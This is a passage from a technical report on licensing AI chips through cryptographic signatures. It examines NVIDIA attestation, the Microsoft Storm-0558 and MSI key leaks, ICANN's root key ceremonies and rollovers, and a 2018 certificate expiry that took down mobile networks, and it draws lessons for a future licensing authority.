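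The bank can also send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which checks it and returns a signed result. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks NVIDIA's accelerators together with the server's main processor. Any such service presumably still depends on NVIDIA for lists of correct measurements and news of revoked certificates.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything an attestation result can contain, including the chip's identity, the status of its certificates, its firmware version, and whether its debugging features are on. The list has no entry for how much work the chip has done or where it is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also notes that NVIDIA's attestation does not establish a machine's location. A regulator could therefore confirm that a chip was a genuine H100 with approved firmware and still not know which country it was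 in. NVIDIA's *Introduction* says the attestation service records the internet address of whoever contacts it, but this is only weak evidence of where the chip is.

### Turning attestation into a licence

The attestation result from NVIDIA's service resembles a licence because it names one chip, contains a nonce and carries NVIDIA's signature. But the result goes to the customer's software, and the chip never checks it. Turning attestation into licensing would require a usage allowance, a chip that refuses to run without a valid licence, and a body entitled to decide who gets one.

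To enforce a licence for a fixed amount of use, a chip must measure how much it has been used. Attestation usually happens once, when a job starts, so a chip that passes can work for months without another check. Existing chips have performance counters that could measure this, but NVIDIA turns them off in its full confidential mode because they might reveal what a customer is doing. A licensing scheme would need a separate counter, or a way for the firmware to read the existing ones while hiding them from everyone else. The chip would also have to subtract its use from the licensed amount, and its reports would need a new entry for the remainder.

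The "ready" setting in step 6 comes closest to stopping a chip from running. NVIDIA (2025) warns operators that if they turn this setting off after attestation, the driver will not load until they reset the whole virtual machine. The setting can therefore already keep a working chip from being used, but the customer controls it and it applies only in confidential mode. An owner who doesn't want attestation can run the chip in ordinary mode.

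An authority could require confidential mode at all times without much loss of performance. In NVIDIA's test of one language model on Blackwell Ultra chips, the mode reduced output by 1% to 7.5%. But it needs particular server processors, and the owner would still control whether it is on. A real licence check would have to work in every mode, inside firmware or circuits that the owner cannot alter, and would need the authority's public key.

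Outsiders would need to examine that firmware closely. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers, the small memory locations through which a computer controls the chip. In confidential mode, 1,042 of about 4.2 million locations still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do. The readable locations may be harmless, but a government would probably want to confirm that before relying on the chip to enforce a law.

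Finally, somebody would need the right to refuse permission to use a chip. NVIDIA decides which firmware is acceptable and which certificates to revoke, but neither decision determines who may use a chip. If NVIDIA revoked a chip's certificate, a bank that insisted on attestation would avoid the chip, but the owner could still train a model on it. NVIDIA can also mark a certificate as on hold, which might suit a chip under investigation, but the hold produces only a warning. A licensing authority would need legal power over the owner as well as an authorisation key.

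Adding these three things would also change what the system has to withstand. Confidential computing is meant to keep data secret and unaltered. NVIDIA and Gu et al. both exclude attacks in which a computer's operator merely stops the work. If NVIDIA's services fail today, new confidential jobs may be unable to start, but running jobs can continue and ordinary mode still works. With licensing, the same failure could eventually stop every chip.

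### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA also has software that checks chips more regularly. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported the announcement on 11 December. NVIDIA described an optional service that data-centre operators would install themselves. After early access as NVIDIA GPU Health, the service became generally available in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, free of charge.

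A small program on each server sends data on the chips' power use, temperature, workload, configuration and errors to NVIDIA's cloud service, and the operator sees it on a dashboard. NVIDIA also collects anonymous information about faults from all participating customers to help predict failures. Operators can inspect the program's source code and see what it sends.

NVIDIA says operators can view their chips by "compute zones", which are groups of machines enrolled at the same site. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, went further and reported that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in. The software might help an honest cloud company find missing equipment, but a smuggler would not install it.

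Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip. According to NVIDIA, the program only reads information and does not change the server's configuration. NVIDIA also denies that its chips contain kill switches.

The service runs a daily integrity check on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Each chip produces signed evidence, and NVIDIA's attestation service returns a pass or a fail. Some licensing schemes would renew licences about as often, so the check could provide useful experience of checking many chips regularly. A failed check appears on the operator's dashboard, but the chip keeps working. Hopper chips, including the H100s already in data centres, can use the monitoring but not the integrity check.

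CBS News has reported that NVIDIA plans to make some foreign cloud providers verify their chips, so monitoring may not remain optional for everyone. NVIDIA would have to enforce the requirement through its contracts, because the monitoring software cannot control the chips.

### Who holds the secret

In attestation, the chip holds a secret and uses it to prove something to an outsider. In public-key licensing, the outsider holds the secret, and the chip only checks signatures. The two kinds of key therefore fail very differently:

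| | Device key | Authorisation key |
|---|---|---|
| Where the secret is | Inside one chip | With the licensing authority |
| Who checks the signature | An outsider | Every chip that accepts the key |
| What a thief can do | Make false reports in one chip's name | License every chip that accepts the key |
| Who must learn of the theft | Outsiders who rely on the reports | The chips themselves |

Someone who extracts a device key can impersonate that chip but cannot sign a licence for it. To impersonate another chip, they must extract that chip's key too. Gu and colleagues note that opening a modern accelerator to reach its internal connections is difficult and likely to destroy it. Even a laboratory that extracted one key a day without failures would need 27 years for 10,000 chips, whereas someone who stole an authorisation key could license all of them without physical access to any.

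Revocation also works much better for device keys than for authorisation keys. A bank that checks a chip wants to know whether the chip's key has been stolen, so it will readily ask NVIDIA's revocation service. News of a stolen authorisation key has to pass through chip owners, who may be using licences issued by the thief.

Attestation has a few keys whose theft would affect many chips. A thief with the key that certifies individual chips could create identities for chips that do not exist, and a thief with NVIDIA's root key could create an entire false certificate chain. A thief could not unlock a licensed chip with either key, but could deceive people who relied on attestation reports. Those people could replace their copy of the root certificate, and NVIDIA would then have to certify the genuine chips again.

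### When the owner is the adversary

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to some server processors could extract the processors' attestation keys. The makers replied that they had not designed the products to resist physical attacks of this kind.

NVIDIA sets a similar limit for its accelerators. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks", such as listening to the connection between the accelerator and the rest of the computer, among the threats NVIDIA tries to stop, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". This seems reasonable for a bank using a reputable cloud company, which guards its buildings and would lose customers if it attacked their data. A licensing authority is in a much worse position, because the person it distrusts may own the chip and have years to attack it in private.

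The research concerned server processors and does not show that anyone can extract the device key from an NVIDIA accelerator. It still matters for accelerators in confidential mode, because they depend on the server's processor to protect the virtual machine that controls them. Gu and colleagues point out that compromising this virtual machine also undermines the accelerator's protection. A licensing authority that accepted a report on the whole system could therefore be deceived even if the accelerator's own key were safe.

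False reports could lead the authority to issue genuine licences to the wrong people. An owner might hide a stockpile of unused licences, or claim that a smuggled chip was still in an approved data centre. The authority could check whether the same chip identity appeared in two places, but it might see nothing unusual if the owner used each stolen key for only one chip.

The authority should therefore treat attestation as one piece of evidence among several. Random inspections and small licences would limit how much an owner could gain from a successful lie.

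## Two thefts of signing keys: Microsoft and MSI

No licensing authority for AI chips exists yet, so the nearest precedents for the theft of an authorisation key are two thefts that became public in 2023. A hacking group used a stolen Microsoft key to read government email, and a ransomware group published keys that the computer maker MSI used to sign firmware.

### A key from 2016

When someone signs in to a Microsoft service, they receive a token, a short signed message that the service accepts as proof of who they are. Anyone with the key that signs these tokens can forge them, just as anyone with the key that signs chip licences could forge licences.

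In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged tokens to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, described the group as affiliated with China. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

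The tokens had valid signatures from a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft's staff replaced such keys by hand, and not often. They stopped replacing them in 2021, after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. Microsoft also had no automatic alert for old keys. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens made it work for company and government accounts too.

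*Storm-0558 Update*, by the security company Wiz, gives the key's expiry date as April 2021, but Microsoft's services still accepted signatures made with the key two years later. An expiry date is only useful if the system checking the signature enforces it, and a chip cannot do that without a trustworthy clock.

### How a customer noticed

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department's security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised alerts about unusual access to mailboxes. On 16 June 2023 an analyst saw several of these alerts and investigated, even though the rule had produced false alarms before. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive subscription, and few if any of the other victims had that subscription.

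Microsoft at first suspected ordinary stolen passwords or infected devices. The Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, although it dates Microsoft's discovery of the forgery to about 26 June. Microsoft also had to clear stored credentials from other systems that might have kept accepting them.

Invalidating the key made the forgeries easier to find. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it, so every new signature had to come from Storm-0558. The group kept trying to use the key for a while, which helped Microsoft work out which accounts the group had entered.

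### A theft without an explanation

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that an insider took the key when it was created and that the adversary had a quantum computer. By the time the Board reported, Microsoft had not established how or when the group got the key, and it lacked the logs that might have shown this.

Microsoft had nevertheless published a probable explanation in September 2023. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of the account, and told the Board so in November. It didn't tell customers until 12 March 2024, when it added a correction to its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). Microsoft considered the errors immaterial, but the Board disagreed because customers had spent six months believing that Microsoft had found the cause and dealt with it. If a company doesn't know how it lost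 a key, it can't rule out that the thief can get back in or took other keys.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other large cloud companies already had controls that Microsoft lacked.

Microsoft has since begun generating and storing these keys in hardware security modules and replacing them automatically, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company had moved the consumer signing service to virtual machines that use confidential computing, and that its engineering teams were adopting a rule to keep security logs for at least two years. By November 2025, Microsoft had made the same change for about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for business accounts, and had limited what many of its keys could sign.

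These changes address weaknesses the Board identified. It is harder to say whether they would have prevented the theft, because Microsoft can describe them only as defences against the methods it suspects the group used.

### MSI's keys

MSI is a Taiwanese company known for gaming computers and motherboards. In spring 2023, a ransomware group called Money Message demanded \$4 million from MSI to return or delete stolen data. Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* reported that the group began publishing the data, saying MSI had decided not to pay.

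The firmware security company Binarly found secret signing keys in the published files. Its *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) lists firmware-signing keys for 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 166. Press reports based on Binarly's findings, including Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*, put the number of products with Boot Guard keys at 116, and nobody seems to have explained the difference.

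Boot Guard, Intel's check on the first firmware a computer runs when it starts, uses two pairs of keys. Fuses in the chipset permanently store a short code calculated from the computer maker's main public key. The maker uses the main key to approve a lower key, and the lower key to approve the firmware. Binarly found the secret halves of both pairs, and MSI cannot rewrite the fuses in computers it has sold. If thieves had taken only the lower key, MSI could in principle have approved a new one, though computers might still have accepted the old one.

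A firmware update should be enough to replace the ordinary firmware-signing keys, but MSI does not appear to have said which keys it replaced. According to Binarly, revoking leaked keys of this kind can take years or be impossible by design, depending on the device.

MSI told customers to install firmware only from its official website. This is sensible advice for owners worried about malicious firmware, but it would not stop an owner who wanted to install altered firmware.

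The damage may extend beyond MSI. Binarly named Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro among the makers of affected devices, but Supermicro told PC Gamer that its current review had found no effect on its products (*Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*). Binarly also reported in *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* that several makers had used the same Boot Guard keys, so a leak from one could expose another's computers.

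Boot Guard keys from another manufacturer, Clevo, also became public in 2025. Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) identified affected devices that had received firmware updates only a few months earlier.

### Central trust and trust fixed in hardware

Microsoft could make a stolen key useless within days because its own services checked the tokens. Microsoft (2023) told customers that they faced no immediate risk and could install improved checking software at their next routine maintenance. MSI had no such control over computers in other people's homes and offices, and some of those computers may never stop accepting the leaked keys.

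A licensed AI chip would be closer to an MSI computer, with the further difficulty that its owner may want the forgery to succeed:

| | Microsoft token | MSI start-up firmware | Chip licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the signature | An online service | The computer | The chip |
| How to stop trust in a stolen key | Change the service | Replace hardware if the key is in fuses | Update the firmware, or replace the chip if the key is in its circuits |
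| Where a forgery leaves a record | In the service's logs | On the computer, if anywhere | On the chip, if anywhere |
| Whom the forgery harms | The account's owner | The computer's owner | The authority and the public |

### Forged licences on disconnected chips

The State Department could detect Storm-0558 because each forged token had to pass through Microsoft's service, which recorded the access. A forged chip licence need not pass through any system the authority can see. The thief signs it on a private computer, someone carries it to a disconnected chip, and the chip starts work without any change in the authority's records. The chip's owner knows about the forgery but has no reason to report it.

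The Board recommends, among other measures, "stateful" tokens. The company records every token it issues, and its services accept only tokens on record. Google rebuilt its sign-in system to rely on them as far as possible. The Board notes that the method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's sign-in system. It would not work for a disconnected chip either, because the chip cannot check the record.

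The authority could still use its records during inspections. An inspector could read the licences a chip had used and compare them with the licences the authority had issued. If 1% of the chips in a data centre had run on forged licences, a random check of 300 chips would find at least one of them with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

This assumes that inspectors know about the data centre and that the chips keep an accurate record. A smuggler would probably keep the chips at a site the inspectors don't know about.

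Some cloud companies also put hidden marks in their tokens, so that a token without the mark can be recognised as a forgery. The Board warns that an adversary might notice the mark and copy it. Marks would also be less useful in chip licences, because the authority would see that one was missing only if somebody showed it the licence.

### A public log of licences

Websites once had a similar problem. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by one of many certificate authorities. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and weeks passed before the fraud became public. Engineers at Google responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Anyone can add a certificate to the logs, but nobody can quietly remove one. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates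 to come with evidence that they were logged. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

Chip licences could work in much the same way, though nobody appears to have built such a system:

1. The authority approves a request and signs the licence.
2. It sends the licence to a log operator, an independent organisation with its own signing key. The operator adds the licence to the log and calculates one short code from all the entries. Anyone who altered or removed an entry would change the code.
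3. The operator signs the code and returns it with a proof that the licence is in the log.
4. The owner delivers the licence, the signed code and the proof to the chip.
5. The chip checks the authority's signature, the operator's signature and the proof. It adds to its usage allowance only if all of them are valid.
6. The authority compares the log with its own list of approved requests. If the log contains a licence the authority never approved, someone else is probably using the key.

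The system depends on step 5, because if the chip accepted licences without a proof, a thief would not log the forged ones. The chip therefore needs the log operator's public key as well as the authority's. This is a modest addition in firmware. Petrie's small security blocks could use the same circuit for both signatures, but would need more circuitry to check the proof.

The proof itself is short. The operator arranges the entries as a tree, in which each code combines the two below it, so doubling the number of entries adds only one code to the proof. A million chips that each used an 18-day licence would need about 20 million licences a year. With codes of 32 bytes, each proof from a log of that size would take up

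$$\lceil \log_2 20{,}000{,}000 \rceil \times 32 = 25 \times 32 = 800 \text{ bytes}.$$

Petrie's 2025 estimate is 2 billion licences a day. At that rate, a year's log would have 730 billion entries and each proof would be 1,280 bytes. The proofs would add about 2.6 terabytes to each day's deliveries, so logging one entry per chip would be better than logging one per block.

A browser will accept a log's signed promise to add a certificate soon, because other people can check later whether the operator kept it. No one can alert a disconnected chip to a broken promise, so the chip should require proof that the entry is already in the log.

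A dishonest operator, or a thief with the operator's key, could also prepare a false version of the log and show it only to the chip. People on the internet can compare the codes they have received and notice a mismatch, but a disconnected chip cannot. To protect it, independent witnesses could sign each code after checking that the log extends the version they saw before. If the chip required signatures from several witnesses, a thief would have to steal their keys too.

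Logging a forged licence would expose the thief, but the chip would still accept it. The authority could then ask the log operators to refuse any more licences signed with the stolen key. Without new proofs, even disconnected chips would run out of allowance. This would give the authority something like Microsoft's power to invalidate a key centrally, which it otherwise lacks when the public key is part of the circuit. It would have to act quickly, though. If licences did not depend on a fresh nonce, a thief could log a large stock of them overnight and use them for years. Limiting the number of log entries per chip would reduce this risk.

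The drawback is that log operators could also stop honest owners' chips, through a breakdown or a refusal. Having several logs, with any two being enough, would make this less likely.

Cloud companies might also object to a public record of how many chips they have and how heavily they use them. Instead of each licence, the operator could publish a code calculated from the licence and a random number. The authority would recognise the codes of licences it had issued, while outsiders could only count the entries. Neither version of the log would expose a licence the authority had mistakenly issued to a shell company, because that licence would be on its list of approvals.

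### Duties of a licensing authority

The Board wrote its recommendations for cloud companies, but many of them suit a licensing authority too.

The authority first needs an inventory of its keys that records who guards each one, when it was created, when it should be retired, which chips accept it and what it can authorise. The 2016 key stayed in force partly because nothing drew attention to its age, and Binarly kept finding leaked keys on devices long after the keys had been published. In *Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft advises its customers to inventory the cryptography they depend on. It has also concluded that continuous checks are more reliable than occasional audits. A licensing authority should test real chips as well as its paperwork, by trying licences signed with retired keys or with keys meant for other batches. Such a test might have revealed that Microsoft's consumer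 key worked on government accounts.

Replacing signing keys regularly limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. The Board suggests automatic monthly replacement. If thefts occurred at random times, a thief would then have a working key for 15 days on average. Replacement works only if chips stop accepting the old key, which is difficult when the key is built into the circuit. The authority will also be tempted to postpone replacements, as Microsoft did after its outage, because a mistake could halt every chip. It could reduce that risk by trying each new key on a small batch of chips first.

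MSI's case shows why the authority should separate duties. Boot Guard's main and lower keys were meant to protect each other, but the stolen files contained both. The files also contained ordinary firmware-signing keys, which potentially made the leak far worse, according to Duo's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*. An authority should keep keys with different functions in separate places under separate staff. The people who approve applications should not also operate the signing equipment, and neither group should be able to alter the signing records.

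Someone independent should hold those records. The Board wants cloud companies to log all access to signing keys, and to keep the logs while a key is active and for at least two years afterwards. An AI chip's hardwired key might have to stay secret for seven years, so the authority would need to keep its logs for at least nine. The State Department could raise the alarm only because it had paid extra for a log, so the authority should also let owners see the licences issued for their chips free of charge.

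If a key is stolen, the authority should disclose the theft promptly, including what it does not yet know. The Board asks cloud companies to do this and to correct their mistakes quickly. Governments that restrain their own AI development because they trust the licences need to know when that trust is no longer safe. The authority might be reluctant to announce a theft, because smugglers would learn that forged licences were available and perhaps which chips accepted them. It could tell governments and log operators at once and publish the details after the most urgent repairs. The authority should also agree beforehand on how it will send warnings. Some of Storm-0558's victims took Microsoft's warnings for spam, and Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password might be a fraud.

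Finally, the authority needs to rehearse its response to a stolen key. When Microsoft invalidated its key, it could issue tokens with another. But if a licensing authority stopped using a stolen key before honest owners' chips could accept a replacement, those chips would soon halt. The authority should therefore practise giving honest owners the new key first, asking the log operators to refuse the old one, and preserving the evidence needed to find out what happened. It could rehearse these steps with a test key and a few hundred chips.

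## The shared custody of the internet's root key

Microsoft and MSI guarded their signing keys in private. By contrast, witnesses watch each use of the key at the top of the internet's address system, and the rules for guarding it are public. Nobody appears to have stolen it since this arrangement began in 2010.

### What the key protects

The domain name system, or DNS, turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. Internet providers and other companies run resolvers, which look up these addresses for their users. An attacker who gave a resolver a false answer could send its users to the wrong computer, so engineers added signatures to the answers under a standard called DNSSEC. The root, at the top of the system, signs a record identifying the key of .org, and .org does the same for example.org. To check the whole chain, a resolver needs to start with only the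 root's public key.

Anyone who stole the secret half of the root key could forge a chain of signatures for any domain name, and every resolver that checks signatures would accept it. The thief would still have to get the forged answers to a victim, and browsers separately check a website's certificate.

If the key were lost instead, its existing signatures would expire after some weeks or months. Resolvers that check signatures would then reject genuine answers, and their users would lose access to much of the internet. The resolvers' operators could restore service by installing a new public key or turning off the checks.

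### Two sites and 21 people

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, looks after the root key through its IANA staff. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) reports that they keep it at two guarded sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and in El Segundo, California, where they held a ceremony in August 2026. Each site has two hardware security modules that contain the key.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out who can use the root key, known technically as the key signing key (KSK). Each of the two sites has seven officers, and a module will sign only after three of them insert their smart cards. Another seven people hold recovery cards, and any five can unlock an encrypted backup. None of the 21 may work for ICANN or Verisign, the American company that maintains the root's records.

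The officers' smart cards stay in deposit boxes inside a safe at the site, and each officer holds the key to one box. All the cards have the same PIN, which appears in the public policy, so their protection comes from the safes, the boxes and the witnesses.

If officers cannot attend in an emergency, IANA's plan allows staff to drill the boxes open. The three-of-seven rule therefore could not physically stop ICANN from using the key on its own, though it would make secret use difficult. In 2008 the US government considered a stricter arrangement, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which several organisations would each have held a share of the key. Rival governments licensing each other's chips would probably need an arrangement closer to this, because witnesses cannot stop the organisation holding the key if it is willing to break the rules openly.

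### From a ceremony to daily signing

The root key has a single task, which is to approve the list of keys used at the root. One of these is a working key at Verisign, which signs the root's records whenever they change. The people who guard the root key meet about once a quarter:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA the public keys for the next calendar quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.
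2. Officers, staff from both organisations and external auditors meet at one of the sites. They follow a written script, and cameras record them.
3. The officers unlock their boxes and take out their cards. At least three insert them into the module, one at a time, and stay for as long as it is active.
4. The participants compare short codes calculated from Verisign's file, to make sure that nobody has altered it.
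5. The module signs a series of approvals, and Verisign publishes each one when it is due.
6. The officers confirm publicly that the ceremony followed the rules. IANA publishes the script, logs and photographs.

Each approval lasts at most 21 days, so a 92-day quarter needs at least five. If someone stole Verisign's working key, the forgeries would stop working within 21 days of the key's withdrawal, unless the thief had also stolen the approvals for later weeks.

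### Working keys for a chip authority

A chip authority could divide the work in the same way, as Intel probably did for On Demand. People could meet once a quarter to approve the keys used to sign licences, since they could not themselves sign the billions of licences a day that Petrie's security blocks might need.

The difficulty is making an approval expire on a chip without a trustworthy clock. A count of licences could replace the date. One version of Petrie's block already keeps a permanent count, with room for about 2,000 licences. A ceremony could therefore approve a working key for, say, licences 201 to 300 on the chips of one batch, which would last about 100 days. Before accepting a licence, each block would have to:

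1. check the signature on the approval, using the root public key in its circuit;
2. confirm that its own identity number belongs to the batch and that its count is between 200 and 299;
3. check the signature on the licence, using the working public key in the approval;
4. confirm that the licence matches its current nonce and covers no more than one day's work.

Someone who stole this working key could run each chip in the batch for at most 100 days of work, and could not run a chip that had already used 300 licences. The authority could also create each working key shortly before using it, and use a different one for each batch without paying for new masks.

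Each block could use the same circuit for both signature checks, but it would need more circuitry to store a 512-bit working key. At six transistors per bit, the key would take about 3,000 transistors, most of the roughly 4,000 that remain after the signature check in Petrie's estimate. Letting a shared part of the chip check the approval would save space, but an attacker could then defeat all the blocks by altering that one part.

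Chips that had been idle would still be on earlier licences, so the authority would have to keep old working keys for them or approve new ones. It would also need a replacement ready in case someone destroyed or stole a working key. IANA has to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which could be too slow for chips with a week's allowance. Approving a spare working key at each ceremony, and keeping it elsewhere, would let the authority continue issuing licences until it could hold another ceremony.

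A thief with the root key could still approve working keys without limit, but the authority would activate the root key for only a few hours each quarter. The ceremony would do nothing about wrongly issued licences, because the people present would approve keys without seeing individual licence applications.

### Eight copies of one key

IANA keeps eight copies of the key, with two modules and two encrypted backups at each of its two sites. In ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), a speaker explained that the second module takes over if the first fails, and that the other site takes over if both fail.

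Every extra copy makes loss less likely and theft more likely. Suppose that each site has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being robbed, all independently. With $n$ sites, the chances of losing the key completely and of having it stolen are

$$P(\text{loss}) = 0.01^n, \qquad P(\text{theft}) = 1 - 0.99^n.$$

| Sites | Chance of loss | Chance of theft |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
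| 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

The second site reduces the chance of loss by as much as it raises the chance of theft, so it is worth having if loss would be worse than theft. A third site would be worth having only if loss were about 100 times worse than theft.

Encryption makes it safer to keep extra backups. Someone who stole one of IANA's backups would also need five of the seven recovery cards to read it. But losing three cards would make the backups unreadable, so IANA asks each cardholder once a year to prove that they still have their card.

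Copies are also vulnerable in transit. If IANA staff lose track of a package containing a new key, even briefly, they must treat the key as compromised and never put it into service. They cannot start using a key until every backup has arrived. These rules would suit a chip authority well, as long as it finished distributing the backups before the factory made the masks, because after that it could not abandon the key without also abandoning the chips.

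Several copies of a key do not help if they all depend on the same ageing equipment. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that IANA created a new root key in 2023 but dropped it because the manufacturer was about to stop supporting the modules that held it. IANA made another key in 2024 for a newer model. If a chip authority's modules became obsolete while chips still relied on its root key, the authority would have to move the key to new modules, which would create another opportunity for theft.

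IANA keeps a retired root key for 30 days and then destroys it at the next ceremony at each site. A chip authority could do the same with working keys, but not with a root key that chips still needed.

### A stuck safe and a pandemic

In February 2020 a safe at the California site would not open, and ICANN postponed a ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled into the safe. Internet users were unaffected because the ceremony was to produce approvals for the following quarter, and Verisign already had those for the current one.

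A few weeks later, the pandemic prevented officers from travelling. Some sent their deposit-box keys to IANA in tamper-evident packaging and followed the next ceremony remotely. Staff signed nine months of approvals instead of three so nobody would have to meet again that year. Approvals may not normally expire more than 180 days ahead. In April 2020, IANA changed its rules to allow extra approvals beyond that limit, which it keeps under guard until they come within it.

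IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) has separate plans for a missed signing, a stolen key and a lost one. In the worst cases, staff create a temporary root key outside the guarded sites, film themselves doing it, and publish the public half for resolver operators to install.

These fallbacks keep the internet working by relaxing the usual safeguards, so an attacker might cause an emergency to get them relaxed. Signing further ahead seems the safest fallback for a chip authority, because it needs no new key and no drilling. But a thief who stole a working key with nine months of approvals could use it for three times as long as one with three months.

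### The rollovers of 2018 and 2026

Replacing the root key is difficult because millions of users depend on resolvers that ICANN does not control. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) describes the usual method. The old key signs a list that includes the new one, and a resolver that keeps receiving the new key for 30 days starts to trust it. Later the new key takes over the signing, and the old one signs its own revocation.

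ICANN began planning the first replacement of the root key in December 2014 and scheduled it for October 2017. Resolvers had recently begun to report which keys they trusted, but the reports were hard to interpret, and ICANN postponed the change by a year. When ICANN replaced the key on 11 October 2018, far fewer users had trouble than anyone had expected, according to its *The Recent KSK Rollover*.

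IANA introduced the second replacement key further in advance, publishing it on its website in July 2024 and adding it to the root's list in January 2025, 21 months before it was due to take over. Even so, nobody knew how many resolvers were ready. In March 2025, Verisign found that up to 90% of the resolvers that reported their keys had accepted the new one. In April 2026, APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific, ran tests through advertisements in people's browsers and found that under 20% of users behind resolvers that check signatures were ready. After APNIC improved the test, 12% of these users appeared to have the new key, 7% appeared not to, and the results for the rest were unclear. APNIC considered the results improbable and attributed much of the problem to its method.

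The new key took over on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan but that some systems were affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN was still assessing the reports of problems, and no count of the failures appears to be public. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption, but mentions an administrator whose older mail servers had stopped delivering messages. If 7% of these users had lacked the new key in October, the problems would surely have been much more visible.

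One well-documented failure involved a year-old ASUS router, which Niiranen (2026) tested the day after the change in *ASUS missed the key*. The router had the latest official firmware, released six weeks earlier, but trusted only the old root key. Four of the ten internet names Niiranen tried did not work, although other resolvers found them. An unofficial version of the firmware had included the new key since February.

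The manufacturer had nothing to gain from keeping the old key, and the owner had installed every update. With licensed chips, the same oversight could stop a whole data centre. A licensing authority could at least check which keys each chip accepts before changing the key.

Revoking a root key also doesn't remove it from every resolver. ICANN revoked the first root key in 2019, but about 0.5% of reporting resolvers still trusted it in March 2025. ICANN plans to revoke the second key on 11 January 2027.

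ICANN now wants to replace the key every three years, according to *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026). The first two keys were each used for about eight years. More frequent changes would give everyone practice, and a manufacturer that forgot the new key would find out sooner. The next change will also introduce a new algorithm. Domain Brief reports that ICANN plans to create an ECDSA key in 2027 and retire the current type in 2029, a year before NIST starts to deprecate ECDSA. A quantum-resistant key would be hard to accommodate because APNIC advises keeping DNS answers below about 1,210 bytes, and one signature from the quantum-resistant algorithm ML-DSA-44 is twice that size.

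### An easier job than licensing chips

The officers at an ICANN ceremony confirm that a file is the right one and that everybody followed the script. People from rival countries can do this without agreeing on policy. ICANN does not decide who may use the internet, and if the officers refused to sign, they would harm all users alike. A chip authority could refuse licences to a single company or country, so its key holders would face much more pressure from governments and customers.

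Resolver operators also want the system to work. They install the new key because their users would complain if they didn't, and in an emergency they can turn off the signature checks, as Niiranen did for individual lookups. A licensed chip must not let its owner turn off the checks, and if its public key is built into the circuit, even a cooperative owner cannot replace it.

Finally, fewer people have a strong reason to steal the root key than to steal a key that controls AI chips. A government might want the root key for spying, but forged answers could expose the theft, and there are usually easier ways to spy. The key to a fleet of AI chips would give smugglers and governments computing power worth billions of dollars, with less risk of exposure. IANA's precautions are therefore a reasonable minimum for a chip authority, but their success so far does not show that they would withstand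 thieves with that much to gain.

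## An expired certificate and the problem of licence delivery

On 6 December 2018, millions of phones in Britain and Japan lost their mobile connection because a certificate in the network equipment's software had expired. The operators did not know about the expiry date. Nobody had attacked the networks or stolen a key, and the equipment was in working order. Licensed chips could fail in a similar way if a new licence did not arrive in time.

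### The failure of 6 December 2018

O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan both used Ericsson software that keeps track of phones and manages their connections. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), issued the same day, gave the main cause as an expired certificate in two versions of this software.

Ofcom, the British regulator, investigated O2's failure. According to its report, *O2 network outage* (2019), the certificate expired at 04:30 and the outage lasted almost 23 hours. All of O2's 25 million direct customers, as well as customers of other companies that use its network, lost mobile data and, at times, calls and texts. O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes but needed about 12 hours to find a fix. The company then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network, and finished at 03:12 the next morning.

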